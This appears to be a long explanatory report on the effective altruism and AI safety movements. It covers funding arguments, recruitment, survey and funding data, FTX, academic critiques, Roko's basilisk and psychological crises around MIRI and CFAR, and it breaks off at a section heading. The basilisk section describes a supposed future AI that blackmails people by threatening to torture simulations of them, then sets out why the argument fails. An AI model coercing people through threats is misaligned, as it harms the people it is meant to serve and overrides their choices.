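That answer depends on multiplying a small probability by an enormous number, which many people distrust. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises to save a trillion trillion lives if you hand over your wallet. You don't believe it, but if you give the promise even one chance in a trillion, the expected value is a trillion lives, and by this reasoning you ought to pay. Anyone could exploit such reasoning by promising a large enough number of lives.

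Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements mostly treat Pascal's mugging as an unwelcome paradox and look for a way out of it. Brennan's second reply is that people who worry about AI generally expect powerful AI long before 2100 and consider a disaster quite likely, so they do not think the danger is tiny. This reply is sound but incomplete, because the argument also depends on the probability that one donor's money makes a difference, which may be minute even if the danger is large. Brennan also concedes that people have no principled place to stop following such arguments, or to "get off the crazy train", as effective altruists put it.

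If AI safety research reduced the risk enough, the case for funding it would not depend on counting future people. If $1 billion cut the risk by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 expected lives among people alive today, four times as many as the bed nets. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years and expects the research to help can therefore prefer it to bed nets without being a longtermist.

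The objection from unknown effects is that nobody knows whether the work lowers the risk. Safety research may make AI more useful and speed up the race, and warnings about AI have encouraged people to build it, as Altman's remarks about Yudkowsky suggest. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of cutting the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is then only one in 50 million. With 10^16 people at stake, that still beats the bed nets, but someone has to justify the 51%, because at 49% the project would raise the expected risk. Bed nets also have unknown long-run effects, so the objection does not simply favour global health. *Topics in Need of Work* points to a defence of this argument by Anthony DiGiovanni, who published several essays on it in 2026, and to two attempted answers. One is, roughly, to set aside the effects one is clueless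 about and decide on the rest, and the other is to bet that a less demanding standard of evidence is correct.

Few effective altruists rely on the multiplication alone. Brennan compares large funders to fruit pickers, who gather more by taking the easy apples from many trees than by stripping the one tree with the most. The first million dollars for a neglected field may pay for its best researchers, while the hundredth million may buy very little. The table doesn't reflect this, because it was calculated as if the donor's last dollar did as much good as the first.

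### From campus group to job

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a typical recruit, using an imaginary student and real organisations. A computer science student who worries about the ethics of technology joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* with the other members and discovers online forums about the future of AI. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings.

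The campus group usually offers a "fellowship", which is a reading course with weekly discussions. Students who like the ideas can go on to a course in AI safety or AI policy, and then perhaps to a paid fellowship of a few months in which an experienced researcher supervises a project. Many also turn to 80,000 Hours, which advises individuals, runs a job board and recommends promising candidates to employers. A grant can then cover someone's living costs while they study or do independent research, so that they have work to show when they apply for jobs. The jobs are at AI companies, research non-profits, universities and policy organisations. Some of the people hired later supervise fellows or advise students themselves.

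80,000 Hours estimates that over a thousand people were working full time on AI risk by 2025, and credits much of the growth to this sort of active recruitment. It benefits from this claim, since recruitment is its business, but public interest in AI would probably not have created as many jobs and training places on its own.

The 2024 EA Survey, the latest full wave, had 2,078 respondents. Of these, 17.9% first heard of EA from a personal contact, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. On a question that allowed several answers, 59.2% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, 45% said personal contact, 34.2% GiveWell and 30.6% an EA group. 80,000 Hours also advertised the survey. Among respondents it did not refer, 11.5% first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours and 53.2% said it had been important in getting them involved.

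Personal ties matter more to highly engaged respondents than to others. Among the highly engaged, 60.9% said that contact with other effective altruists had been important, compared with 26.5% of the rest. For EA groups, the figures were 40.5% and 19%. This is consistent with friendships drawing people in, though keen members also have more chances to make friends.

Many people in effective altruism don't fit the picture of the campus recruit. The median respondent first got involved at 24, and the share who were undergraduates fell from 17.7% in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024. Only 28.7% said their main way of doing good was full-time work on a cause, while 26.5% mainly gave money. Nobody has published figures for how many people get involved and then drop out. Some who become deeply involved come to depend on a single network for friends, advice, funding and work, and a few turn against it, as Ziz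 LaSota did after starting out in EA.

### Which causes members put first

Global health and poverty was clearly the top cause in the 2015 EA Survey. *EA Survey 2019 Series* still lists global poverty first among the 1,687 people who chose a top cause, followed by climate change and then AI. Support for prioritizing AI has grown ever since the survey first asked about it.

In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report about 1,850 answers for each cause. Respondents could mark more than one cause as a top priority.

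| Cause, 2024 | Share calling it a top priority |
|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 21% |
| Biosecurity | 15% |
| Mental health | 5% |

The first two causes were tied on average ratings, so the movement had not abandoned the poor. But its most committed members lean towards AI. When Pedersen and Moss asked how EA should divide its resources, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. A newcomer who joins through a malaria charity will therefore tend to meet more people who work on AI as they get more involved. The survey does not show whether engagement changes people's minds or whether those who care less about AI drift away.

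The respondents were neutral on average about the longtermist claim that effects on the very long-term future matter most, but one cluster agreed with it and another disagreed. When a reader suggested that people now worry about AI for near-term reasons, the survey team answered that respondents who rate AI highly give almost twice as much to the longtermist category as others do. The far future therefore still seems to matter to many of them.

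About 40% fewer people took part in 2024 than in 2022. Keen members are probably over-represented, which would make AI look more popular than it is.

### The money, before and after FTX

No single source adds up AI safety funding year by year. For Open Philanthropy's early grants, the best available figures come from Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-made reference site that draws on a LessWrong overview. It lists $336 million for AI safety between 2017 and 2024, though one of the site's two automated checks could not confirm the number. That averages $42 million a year, close to the overview's figure of $46 million for 2023. The overview described Open Philanthropy as probably the largest funder of AI safety in the world that year. The $336 million was about 12% of what the organisation gave away between 2017 and 2024, so its funding turned towards AI much less than effective altruism's career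 advice and most committed members did.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives later figures that cover more funders. It warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money appears twice because funders also give to one another. Adding up the rows below would therefore not give a reliable total.

| Year | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2024 | Open Philanthropy | $336 million for AI safety over eight years |
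| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $46 million for AI safety |
| 2025 | Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | Over $60 million, more than double 2024 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million, in a round where AI took some 86% |
| 2026 | Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million planned |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million planned |

The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, according to the notes to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Longview had apparently moved more than half as much in half a year as Open Philanthropy did in eight years. The estimate of how the Survival and Flourishing Fund split its funding between cause areas comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted 89 recommended organisations based on their websites.

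Donors had expected this kind of money several years earlier. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist and former Jane Street trader, had set out to earn a fortune and give it away. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation opened the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund's staff hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, and they backed researchers, media projects and organisations concerned with AI and the long-term future. Ahmed and colleagues think these grants strengthened the movement and widened its influence on how outsiders think about AI.

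FTX went bankrupt that November and the Future Fund dissolved. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. People who had planned their work around the fund's grants had to find other support, and EA grantmaking as a whole began what *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) calls "a steady downward trend". The post also reports signs that AI was drawing money away from global health in 2025, but according to a later note, newer data change some of its conclusions.

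The damage went beyond money. Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the EA Survey, surveyed members again at the turn of 2024. A summary on Longterm Wiki describes falling satisfaction and growing disengagement, with complaints about leadership and too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. FTX was one cause among several, and the survey could not separate their effects. People also still disagree about whether the movement shares the blame for the fraud. Brennan points out that effective altruists universally condemned it, and that any large movement will contain people who do evil things. Critics answer that a movement gives people an excuse to cut corners when it encourages them to get rich in order to do good and then celebrates them for it. Both views can be right, since a movement can sincerely condemn a fraud that it made easier to commit.

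Li, McCurdy and colleagues report in *CEA is growing again* that about 25% more people took part in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025, after two years of decline. These are the centre's own counts, and they measure attendance and activity, which can rise even if trust does not.

By 2026 the largest funder depended less on one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz, who had given over $4 billion through Open Philanthropy. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. Those donors gave more than $100 million in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025. Coefficient Giving still funds both halves of the movement. It set aside $175 million in 2026 for charities that GiveWell recommends, and in October it gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, according to Epoch AI's *Support Us*.

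### The academic dispute

In 2024 the journal *First Monday* published a special issue on AI and power. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argued that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes them at length. Two papers in the issue have shaped most later academic criticism of the AI safety movement.

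Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group of people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. These activities support one another. For example, a forecast that AGI is near gives people a reason to change careers, and new recruits write papers that other members discuss on the forums. Members then carry the ideas into companies, universities and government. On this account, the moral conviction that AI threatens humanity and the technical research about that threat grow together, so outsiders need to understand the community's culture to judge its claims.

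This is strong evidence about how the ideas spread but weak evidence about whether they are true, since climate scientists also share values, training and funders. The main worry is that people who read one another's work and depend on the same donors may stop noticing their mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the study as a warning about intellectual monoculture and heavy reliance on reputation, and proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials and let outsiders check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that by working outside universities, researchers avoided academia's burdens but may have lost some of its strengths.

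In "The TESCREAL Bundle", Timnit Gebru and Torres make the much larger claim that seven movements descend from early twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their evidence, which comes from leading figures' writings, journalists' reports on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics.

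Gebru and Torres first point out that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, and that the other movements emerged close to it. They then point to people who belong to several of the movements and to a shared expectation of either paradise or doom. They also cite discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism. Finally, they name billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That far exceeds everything in the funding table above, so most of it presumably went into companies and other ventures rather than safety research.

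Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it must carry, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can design a test that would show it to be safe. They conclude that developers should build systems with well-defined uses, and that companies which call the pursuit of AGI a safety project are escaping responsibility for the harm they do now.

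Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI may transform the world soon and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Knowing about these shared assumptions helps outsiders follow the quarrel. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Brennan sees the main disagreement with Torres as a factual one, about whether AI could kill everyone within a few decades.

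The survey supports Brennan on the first point. Respondents were split over longtermism and mildly sceptical that digital minds will account for most of the value in the future, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared creed. The survey is weaker evidence about the leaders and donors whom Gebru and Torres chiefly write about, since a few people with money can set a movement's direction whatever its members think. Intellectual ancestry also does not prove what anyone believes today. The evidence of discriminatory attitudes is more direct. The interest in "human biodiversity" among LessWrong users in 2013 shows that Gebru and Torres did not invent the problem, though a forum survey cannot show how much such views influence AI research.

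Other researchers have objected to the division into two camps. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) argues that the labels mislead because longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and a biased police algorithm is a matter of safety for the people it affects. The paper appeared before the special issue, but the dispute has continued. *Whose Safety?* (2026) combines both lines of criticism and applies them to the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which set out the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies write these documents themselves, without consulting the communities their systems affect. This objection does not depend on any connection between effective altruism and eugenics.

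## Roko's basilisk and the hold of singularity ideas on newcomers

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might torture people who had known about existential risks and given too little money to reduce them. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject. Users later called the argument Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely reading the argument was supposed to put the reader in danger.

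Roko built the argument on timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had proposed for choices that someone else can predict.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard puzzle about such choices. A being that is very good at predicting people sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The contents are fixed before you choose.

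| | It expected you to take one box | It expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, recommends taking both boxes. Your choice cannot change what is already in them, and whatever they contain, you get $1,000 more by taking both. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Taking one box does better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the predictor does not need to be perfect. Scott Aaronson points out in a comment under his *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that it only needs to calculate the probabilities of your choices.

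The predictor presumably achieves this accuracy by working through something like your own reasoning. The same calculation then takes place twice, in the predictor's model and in your head. Under timeless decision theory, you choose as if you were setting the result of both calculations. If the result is "one box", the predictor will have put in the million. The prediction matches your choice because both come from the same calculation, not because your choice affects the past.

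Timeless decision theory does not treat every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose a gene gives people both a liking for chewing gum and a throat disease, and that gum itself is harmless. Chewing gum is then evidence that you have the gene, but giving it up would not protect you. The gene is not a copy of your reasoning, so a timeless decision theorist would chew the gum.

Yudkowsky never finished the theory. *So You Want to Save the World*, a survey of open problems in AI safety, lists developing a version "with the bugs worked out" as one of them.

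### The argument, step by step

Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on 23 July 2010. The fullest reconstructions are the LessWrong and RationalWiki pages, both titled *Roko's basilisk*. RationalWiki is hostile to LessWrong. Together, the two pages give an argument with five premises.

1. People build a superintelligence that pursues humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This was Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.
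2. This AI would want to have existed sooner. Over 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them.
3. It can work out what people who lived before it knew and did. If they are dead, it can build simulations of them and punish those. The threat frightens people who think that an accurate simulation of them would *be* them.
4. Some of those people can predict the AI in turn, well enough to know whether it would carry out a threat.
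5. The AI uses timeless decision theory. Its decision and people's forecasts of that decision are therefore linked, as the prediction and the choice are in Newcomb's problem.

LessWrong's wiki explains the last step with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob but has read the program he will run. If that program would make Bob hurt her unless she leaves him money, and she is certain that he will exist, she has a reason to pay him before he is born. If Bob used causal decision theory, Alice would see from the program that he would not punish her, because doing so could not change whether she had paid.

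Roko concluded that a benevolent AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income. The AI would be especially likely to target people who had thought about the argument, since they were the most likely to model its behavior accurately.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) shows that Roko concluded nearly the opposite of what people usually attribute to him, which is that readers should help build the AI. When another user said that such threats would produce a mob at the Singularity Institute's gates, Roko answered, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to choose a goal for its AI that ruled out such threats. But his post also offered worried donors a way out, which was to buy a lottery ticket and commit to donating any winnings. On the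 "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of them would win and donate. When asked whether he was really doing this, Roko said "sure".

### Where the argument fails

Commenters on LessWrong objected at once that the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat. Once it exists, the donations have been made or withheld, and torture would use up resources without changing that. This argument is enough for a causal decision theorist, but not for someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where the money is also already in place. Yudkowsky set out further objections on Reddit in 2014 that apply even if timeless decision theory is correct.

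One objection is that Alice has read Bob's program, but nobody has read the program of a superintelligence that does not exist. A frightened reader has only a vague picture of such an AI, and that picture would be the same whether or not the real AI later punished anyone, so the AI gains nothing by punishing. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

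The AI would also do best if people believed the threat and complied, and it then did not torture those who refused. To rule this out, people would need even more detailed knowledge of the AI, which they have no reason to seek.

Yudkowsky had already recommended a third defence in 2010, which was to accept trades that benefit both sides and ignore blackmail. A blackmailer gains nothing by threatening someone who never gives in. In another discussion he applied similar reasoning to two people splitting $10. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other person demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below five in six. The other person then gets a little under $5 on average, so they would have done better to ask for half. But nobody has proved in general that a rational agent can make itself immune to blackmail, and one LessWrong user admitted in 2010 that he could not formally distinguish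 blackmail from other kinds of bargaining.

The first premise also has a problem. People do not want an AI to torture them, so an AI that did what people want would not do it. Yudkowsky put the probability of such torture at about zero and said that if he expected a design to behave that way, he would build a different one. RationalWiki adds that accurately simulating a dead person would require information that no longer exists. A reader can just as easily imagine an AI that rewards its helpers and leaves everyone else alone, as one commenter on LessWrong's wiki suggested, and Roko gave no good reason to expect his AI instead.

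### The deletion and the ban

In his first reply, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail, though he doubted anyone knew enough to make the second danger real. In a further notice, quoted by Singler (2016) in *Don't read this post*, he wrote that the original post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that he would ban all comments on the topic.

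In 2014 Yudkowsky said that he had never thought Roko was right. He said he had been shocked that Roko believed he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, and promptly published it. He had also feared that some variant might work, and saw no possible benefit to anyone from learning about it. This account fits most of what he wrote in 2010, but he had not made it clear at the time. In his reply to Roko, he wrote of "a genuinely dangerous thought" and of superintelligences gaining a stronger motive to do evil, so it is understandable that some readers concluded he was frightened of the argument itself.

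LessWrong users call such an idea an information hazard, meaning true or plausible information that could do harm if it became known. The term "basilisk", for information that directly harms whoever takes it in, comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which vandals spray-paint a deadly image on walls. Yudkowsky held that experts should never discuss such hazards in public, even to explain why one does not work, because someone else might find a way to make it work.

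The ban stopped the people it was supposed to protect, those already frightened by the basilisk, from asking on LessWrong what was wrong with it. In December 2010 the dispute resumed under *Best career models for doing research?*, an unrelated discussion. One user said he was withholding a reply because it might make the idea more dangerous to people who only half understood it. He suspected that others were doing the same, which would explain why most of those who spoke up opposed the ban. Another user found that one of his comments had disappeared without notice. Several objected that members of a forum devoted to "refining the art of human rationality" should not have to take one man's word about what was safe to read. RationalWiki also describes a poster who threatened to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely every time he saw a deletion, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

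The ban also made the post famous. Outsiders had to piece the argument together from fragments, and by 2014 it had appeared in *Slate* and the webcomic xkcd. In *Today's xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, a member wrote that Yudkowsky's explanation cleared things up and that he should have given it years earlier. The ban had ended by October 2015. The lesson given on LessWrong's wiki is that visible censorship can spread a hazard, though a commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that people only hear about censorship that fails.

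### How many readers were distressed

The accounts from 2010 are short. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, who had evidently met the idea before he posted it, had been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky referred in his notice to "at least some readers" but did not say how many or what had happened to them. Later that year Roko wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." He thought he had carelessly exposed himself to a roughly one-in-500 chance of enormous harm.

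Later writers made stronger claims on less evidence. *Slate*'s David Auerbach wrote that at least some members believed all the premises. RationalWiki reports serious distress even among people who were fairly sure the argument was silly. In other retellings, the nightmares became nervous breakdowns, which neither Roko nor Yudkowsky had mentioned. LessWrong's wiki answers that these writers cite no evidence except the moderation itself, and quotes the user Gwern, who said only a few people seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. LessWrong has its own reputation to defend, but it is right that nobody has produced a count of the people affected.

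In 2014 Yudkowsky said that nobody had "actually been bitten" by the basilisk. In context he seems to have meant that nobody had given a future AI a real reason to hurt them, so the remark does not contradict what he wrote in 2010. The surviving evidence suggests that a few people were frightened and many more rejected the argument. A person can also be frightened by an argument without accepting it. Someone who gives it a one in 500 chance of being right may still lose sleep if the threat is endless torture.

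### What gripped newcomers

Roko said he regretted more than the basilisk and wished he had never followed the first link that led him to transhumanism and the singularity.

In the December 2010 thread he had tried to show how much was at stake. He supposed that the singularity would come in 100 years, and that the chance of a good one would fall steadily to zero as people put off the necessary work. With about 80 billion galaxies in the observable universe and about 3.2 billion seconds in a century, each second of delay would lose humanity 25 galaxies. One reader reported "a wave of chills" and welcomed it as a sign of learning to feel the size of large numbers. Another dismissed the idea that so much depended on the next century as "a fun fantasy".

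Readers also disputed the figures. One suggested that only about 4% of the observable universe is within reach, and another gave a 10% chance that events on Earth in the next century would decide the fate of all those galaxies. With both corrections, the loss is still about one galaxy every nine seconds. Such arguments may hold people partly because a reader can object to every number and still be left with a result that makes an ordinary career look trivial. The calculation does fail if other civilisations would fill the galaxies anyway, because humanity's failure would not then waste them.

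The thread had started with a practical question from a reader in Finland, who wrote, "Ideally, I'd like to save the world," and was considering doing freelance journalism one week a month to pay for three weeks of research. Others advised him to get a doctorate, or to earn enough money to fund someone more brilliant. They estimated that Bostrom's Oxford institute cost about $400,000 a year.

Such plans could strain families. The day before the basilisk post, Roko had written about altruists who felt guilty for neglecting the people they loved. According to RationalWiki, he said that some of the institute's donors had partners who threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. The basilisk threat would have been especially hard on these donors, because it was aimed at people who gave a great deal but kept something back.

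A commenter in the December thread, apparently Roko again, said he had spent five years learning about these problems, including at the Singularity Institute and in Oxford. He had concluded that most people were selfish and that anyone who tried to help would bear the whole burden and almost certainly fail. He called the future "an impending train wreck". Another commenter offered him a hug and said that saving the train was worth a try, since everyone was on it.

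### The religious reading

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that hopes and fears like these resemble early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three features of that thought in popular books about robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies.

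*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) draws most of its evidence from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both think the body limits the mind and expect people to escape it by copying their minds into machines. They also expect future computers to simulate the dead so precisely that the simulation would amount to resurrection. In their account, technological evolution replaces God's plan and makes the outcome certain. Most of the writers Geraci discusses reject the God of the Bible, but Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest". Geraci contrasts their views with those in Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals for new factory robots and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. He concludes that a society's religious background affects the stories its engineers tell. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends Geraci's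 account to the "more contemporary emissaries" of Moravec and Kurzweil.

Roko's post fits this pattern closely. Like the machines Moravec and Kurzweil imagined, Roko's brings back the dead, but to punish them rather than save them. LessWrong's general view of AI fits less well, because Geraci's main authors are optimists who think the new world is bound to come, whereas Yudkowsky expects disaster unless people prevent it.

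In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the basilisk episode as "implicit religion", a religious pattern in the commitments of people who consider themselves secular. Her evidence includes how the argument draws on older religious arguments, how anxiously people on the forum reacted, and how people imagined the singularity as a being with intentions. She finds it significant that this happened among people who openly derided religion.

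The closest religious parallel is Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because hell would be infinitely worse than anything believers give up. Roko's AI, however, would have a motive to punish people only if they modelled it accurately and might give in, so they can protect themselves by refusing to be blackmailed. Ignoring Pascal's God offers no such protection, because his existence does not depend on what people think.

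Singler also sets aside whether the argument is valid, and her reading cannot answer that question. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a paper posted on the EA Forum, by contrast suggests that unexamined religious narratives led Toby Ord to overrate the risk from AI compared with climate change. It also compares AI researchers with evangelical Christians and climate scientists. The example of climate scientists shows that a warning can sound apocalyptic and still have good evidence behind it.

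### The case that an argument persuaded them

In the journalist John Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky says no when asked whether he is religious in any way. This does not refute Singler, who studies people who would say the same. A better reply is that people accepted an argument about what machines would be able to do, and machines have since become far more capable.

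LessWrong's surveys give this some support. As AI improved, the site's users moved their forecasts for the singularity much earlier, as one would expect from people who respond to evidence, whereas prophets whose predictions fail tend to postpone the date. Progress in AI makes superintelligence more plausible, but it is weaker evidence about whether people could correct a superintelligence that had bad goals, and it is no evidence for the basilisk.

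Later progress in AI cannot explain why these ideas gripped people in 2010. One participant in the December thread expected working copies of human brains to be at least 80 years away and friendly AI to be very hard to build. Another complained that most people on LessWrong knew little about the previous 20 years of machine learning. The attraction for these early readers must have come from the reasoning itself, the size of the stakes or the company of people who cared about those stakes.

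The chance to be one of very few people working on AI safety also mattered to some. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Prometheus describes applying for AI safety jobs and being told that each had 400 to 700 applicants. Prometheus writes that AI safety used to be the "Extremely Neglected, Yet Conveniently Super Important Thing" but is no longer neglected. Prometheus still believes it is important but finds it hard to justify competing for such jobs when almost anything else would be easier.

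## Psychological crises around MIRI and CFAR

In the mid-2010s, LessWrong readers who wanted to help with AI safety could practise the forum's methods at a CFAR workshop, and some went on to work at MIRI. Over the next few years, several people in the circle around the two organisations had psychotic episodes, many of them in about 2017. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an account of hers in 2021. The people who were there disagree about what caused the crises, though hardly anyone disputes that they happened.

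### What the workshops taught, and to whom

CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020, according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, a 2025 announcement by CFAR's president, Anna Salamon. At each, about 25 participants and a handful of instructors stayed together in a large house, took classes all day and talked into the evening. The fee was $3,900.

Most of the exercises were practical. To make a "trigger-action plan", you choose a cue and an action to follow it, such as writing down the day's hardest task first whenever you sit down at your desk. In "goal factoring", you list your reasons for doing something and look for an easier way to satisfy each one. In a "resolve cycle", you try to solve a problem outright before a five-minute timer runs out. Some classes were more personal. In one, participants considered the "Hamming question", named after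 the mathematician Richard Hamming: what is the most important problem in your life, and why are you not working on it? In "comfort zone exploration", people try things they normally avoid.

There is a little evidence that CFAR's workshops helped. In a randomised trial CFAR ran with 50 participants, those who attended a workshop became less neurotic and more confident in their own abilities. Participants and their loved ones reported these changes in questionnaires, presumably knowing who had attended. Jennifer Kahn, who wrote about CFAR for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2016, found the techniques useful for changing her own habits but criticised the groupthink, jargon and lack of privacy.

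At first CFAR taught a wide range of people. It gave classes for the Thiel Fellowship, and Jaan Tallinn paid for Estonian students to attend workshops. It also helped run a summer programme for potential MIRI researchers. In December 2016 it announced that it would focus on people working to reduce the risk from AI. One LessWrong commenter estimated in 2021 that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Another replied that this had been true for some years but no longer was. Instructors who encouraged participants to talk about their weaknesses could therefore also have been assessing them for a job.

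Brennan thinks CFAR sometimes failed to keep developing classes, managing staff and giving therapy separate. But CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped techniques that did not seem to help. Most of the reported crises happened outside the classes, among people who had worked, lived or socialised around the two organisations for years.

### Taylor's account

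After a master's degree at Stanford, Taylor turned down a better-paid job at Google to join MIRI in 2015. She left in June 2017 and published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on LessWrong in October 2021. A former member of Leverage Research had just described her time there, and another writer had said that established rationalist communities had excellent norms for preventing such experiences. Taylor thought that claim was definitely false.

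Taylor saw much of what she describes herself. Early in 2017, the year after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world-class Go player, people around her began to expect human-level AI much sooner. MIRI became very secretive. Its leaders told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project would have to reveal that they were on one. Researchers were supposed to go instead to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. When Taylor wanted to publish a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, others discouraged her, saying that open discussion among rationalists would make it come sooner. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted human-level AI would come so soon, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. In a later edit, she added that Yudkowsky would reject this argument.

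She also describes "debugging", in which one person helps another find and change hidden beliefs and motives. Taylor recalls that Salamon did a lot of it, and that people debugged those below them but not those above. She notes that ordinary therapists also have power over their clients, but are expected to treat strangers. Another person who knew CFAR from the inside remembered debugging Salamon in turn and said the debugger's role was to assist, but also admitted deferring to her too readily at first.

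Taylor gradually came to feel that nobody else could solve the alignment problem and that it was therefore her responsibility. This is close to the "heroic responsibility" of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. In a follow-up that December, *Occupational Infohazards*, she adds that her job required her to think about AI systems that might torture enormous numbers of people. MIRI's leaders considered this unlikely but bad enough to matter for their plans, and kept some of the mathematics of threats and extortion secret.

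The breakdown came in September and October 2017, three or four months after she left MIRI. She took a psychedelic drug, lost three nights of sleep and began to hallucinate. Friends looked after her at home for about a week before she went into a psychiatric hospital. She believed she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world. For days she lay still because she feared moving would hurt the people around her. She was then severely depressed for months.

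Taylor blames the rule against discussing the frightening ideas more than the ideas themselves. MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors on the grounds that its work was important, but it kept secret the information they needed to judge that claim, along with much of what they needed to judge whether the secrecy was justified. She says it is no surprise that she came to think her own thoughts could help to destroy the world, after hearing for more than a year that a blog post might.

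The delusions closely resemble her work, but this is weak evidence that the work caused the illness, because people build delusions from whatever is already on their minds. A devout person may believe that the devil is speaking to them, but this does not show that going to church made them ill. Taylor observed the rules about secrecy directly, however, and they would have strained many people whether or not they caused a psychosis.

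Taylor knew less about other people's crises. In her first post, she says at least three other people in the immediate social circle had gone into psychiatric hospitals, one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. Taylor also mentions two suicides connected with LaSota's circle, one of them in 2018. She concedes that not all of these people were employees of MIRI or CFAR, which makes it hard to hold the organisations responsible.

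Fear influenced some of her inferences. She imagined a MIRI executive having her killed, though she thought this very unlikely. She later said that a third-hand rumour about past discussions of violence had made the fear seem more reasonable, but that she had never heard such talk herself. The arrest of LaSota and three others at a protest against CFAR in 2019 made her more worried about what might happen to critics.

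Despite this, Taylor did not regret choosing MIRI over Google. She had done some of her best research at MIRI, and she thought that ordinary companies also damage their employees.

### Alexander's reply, and Vassar's

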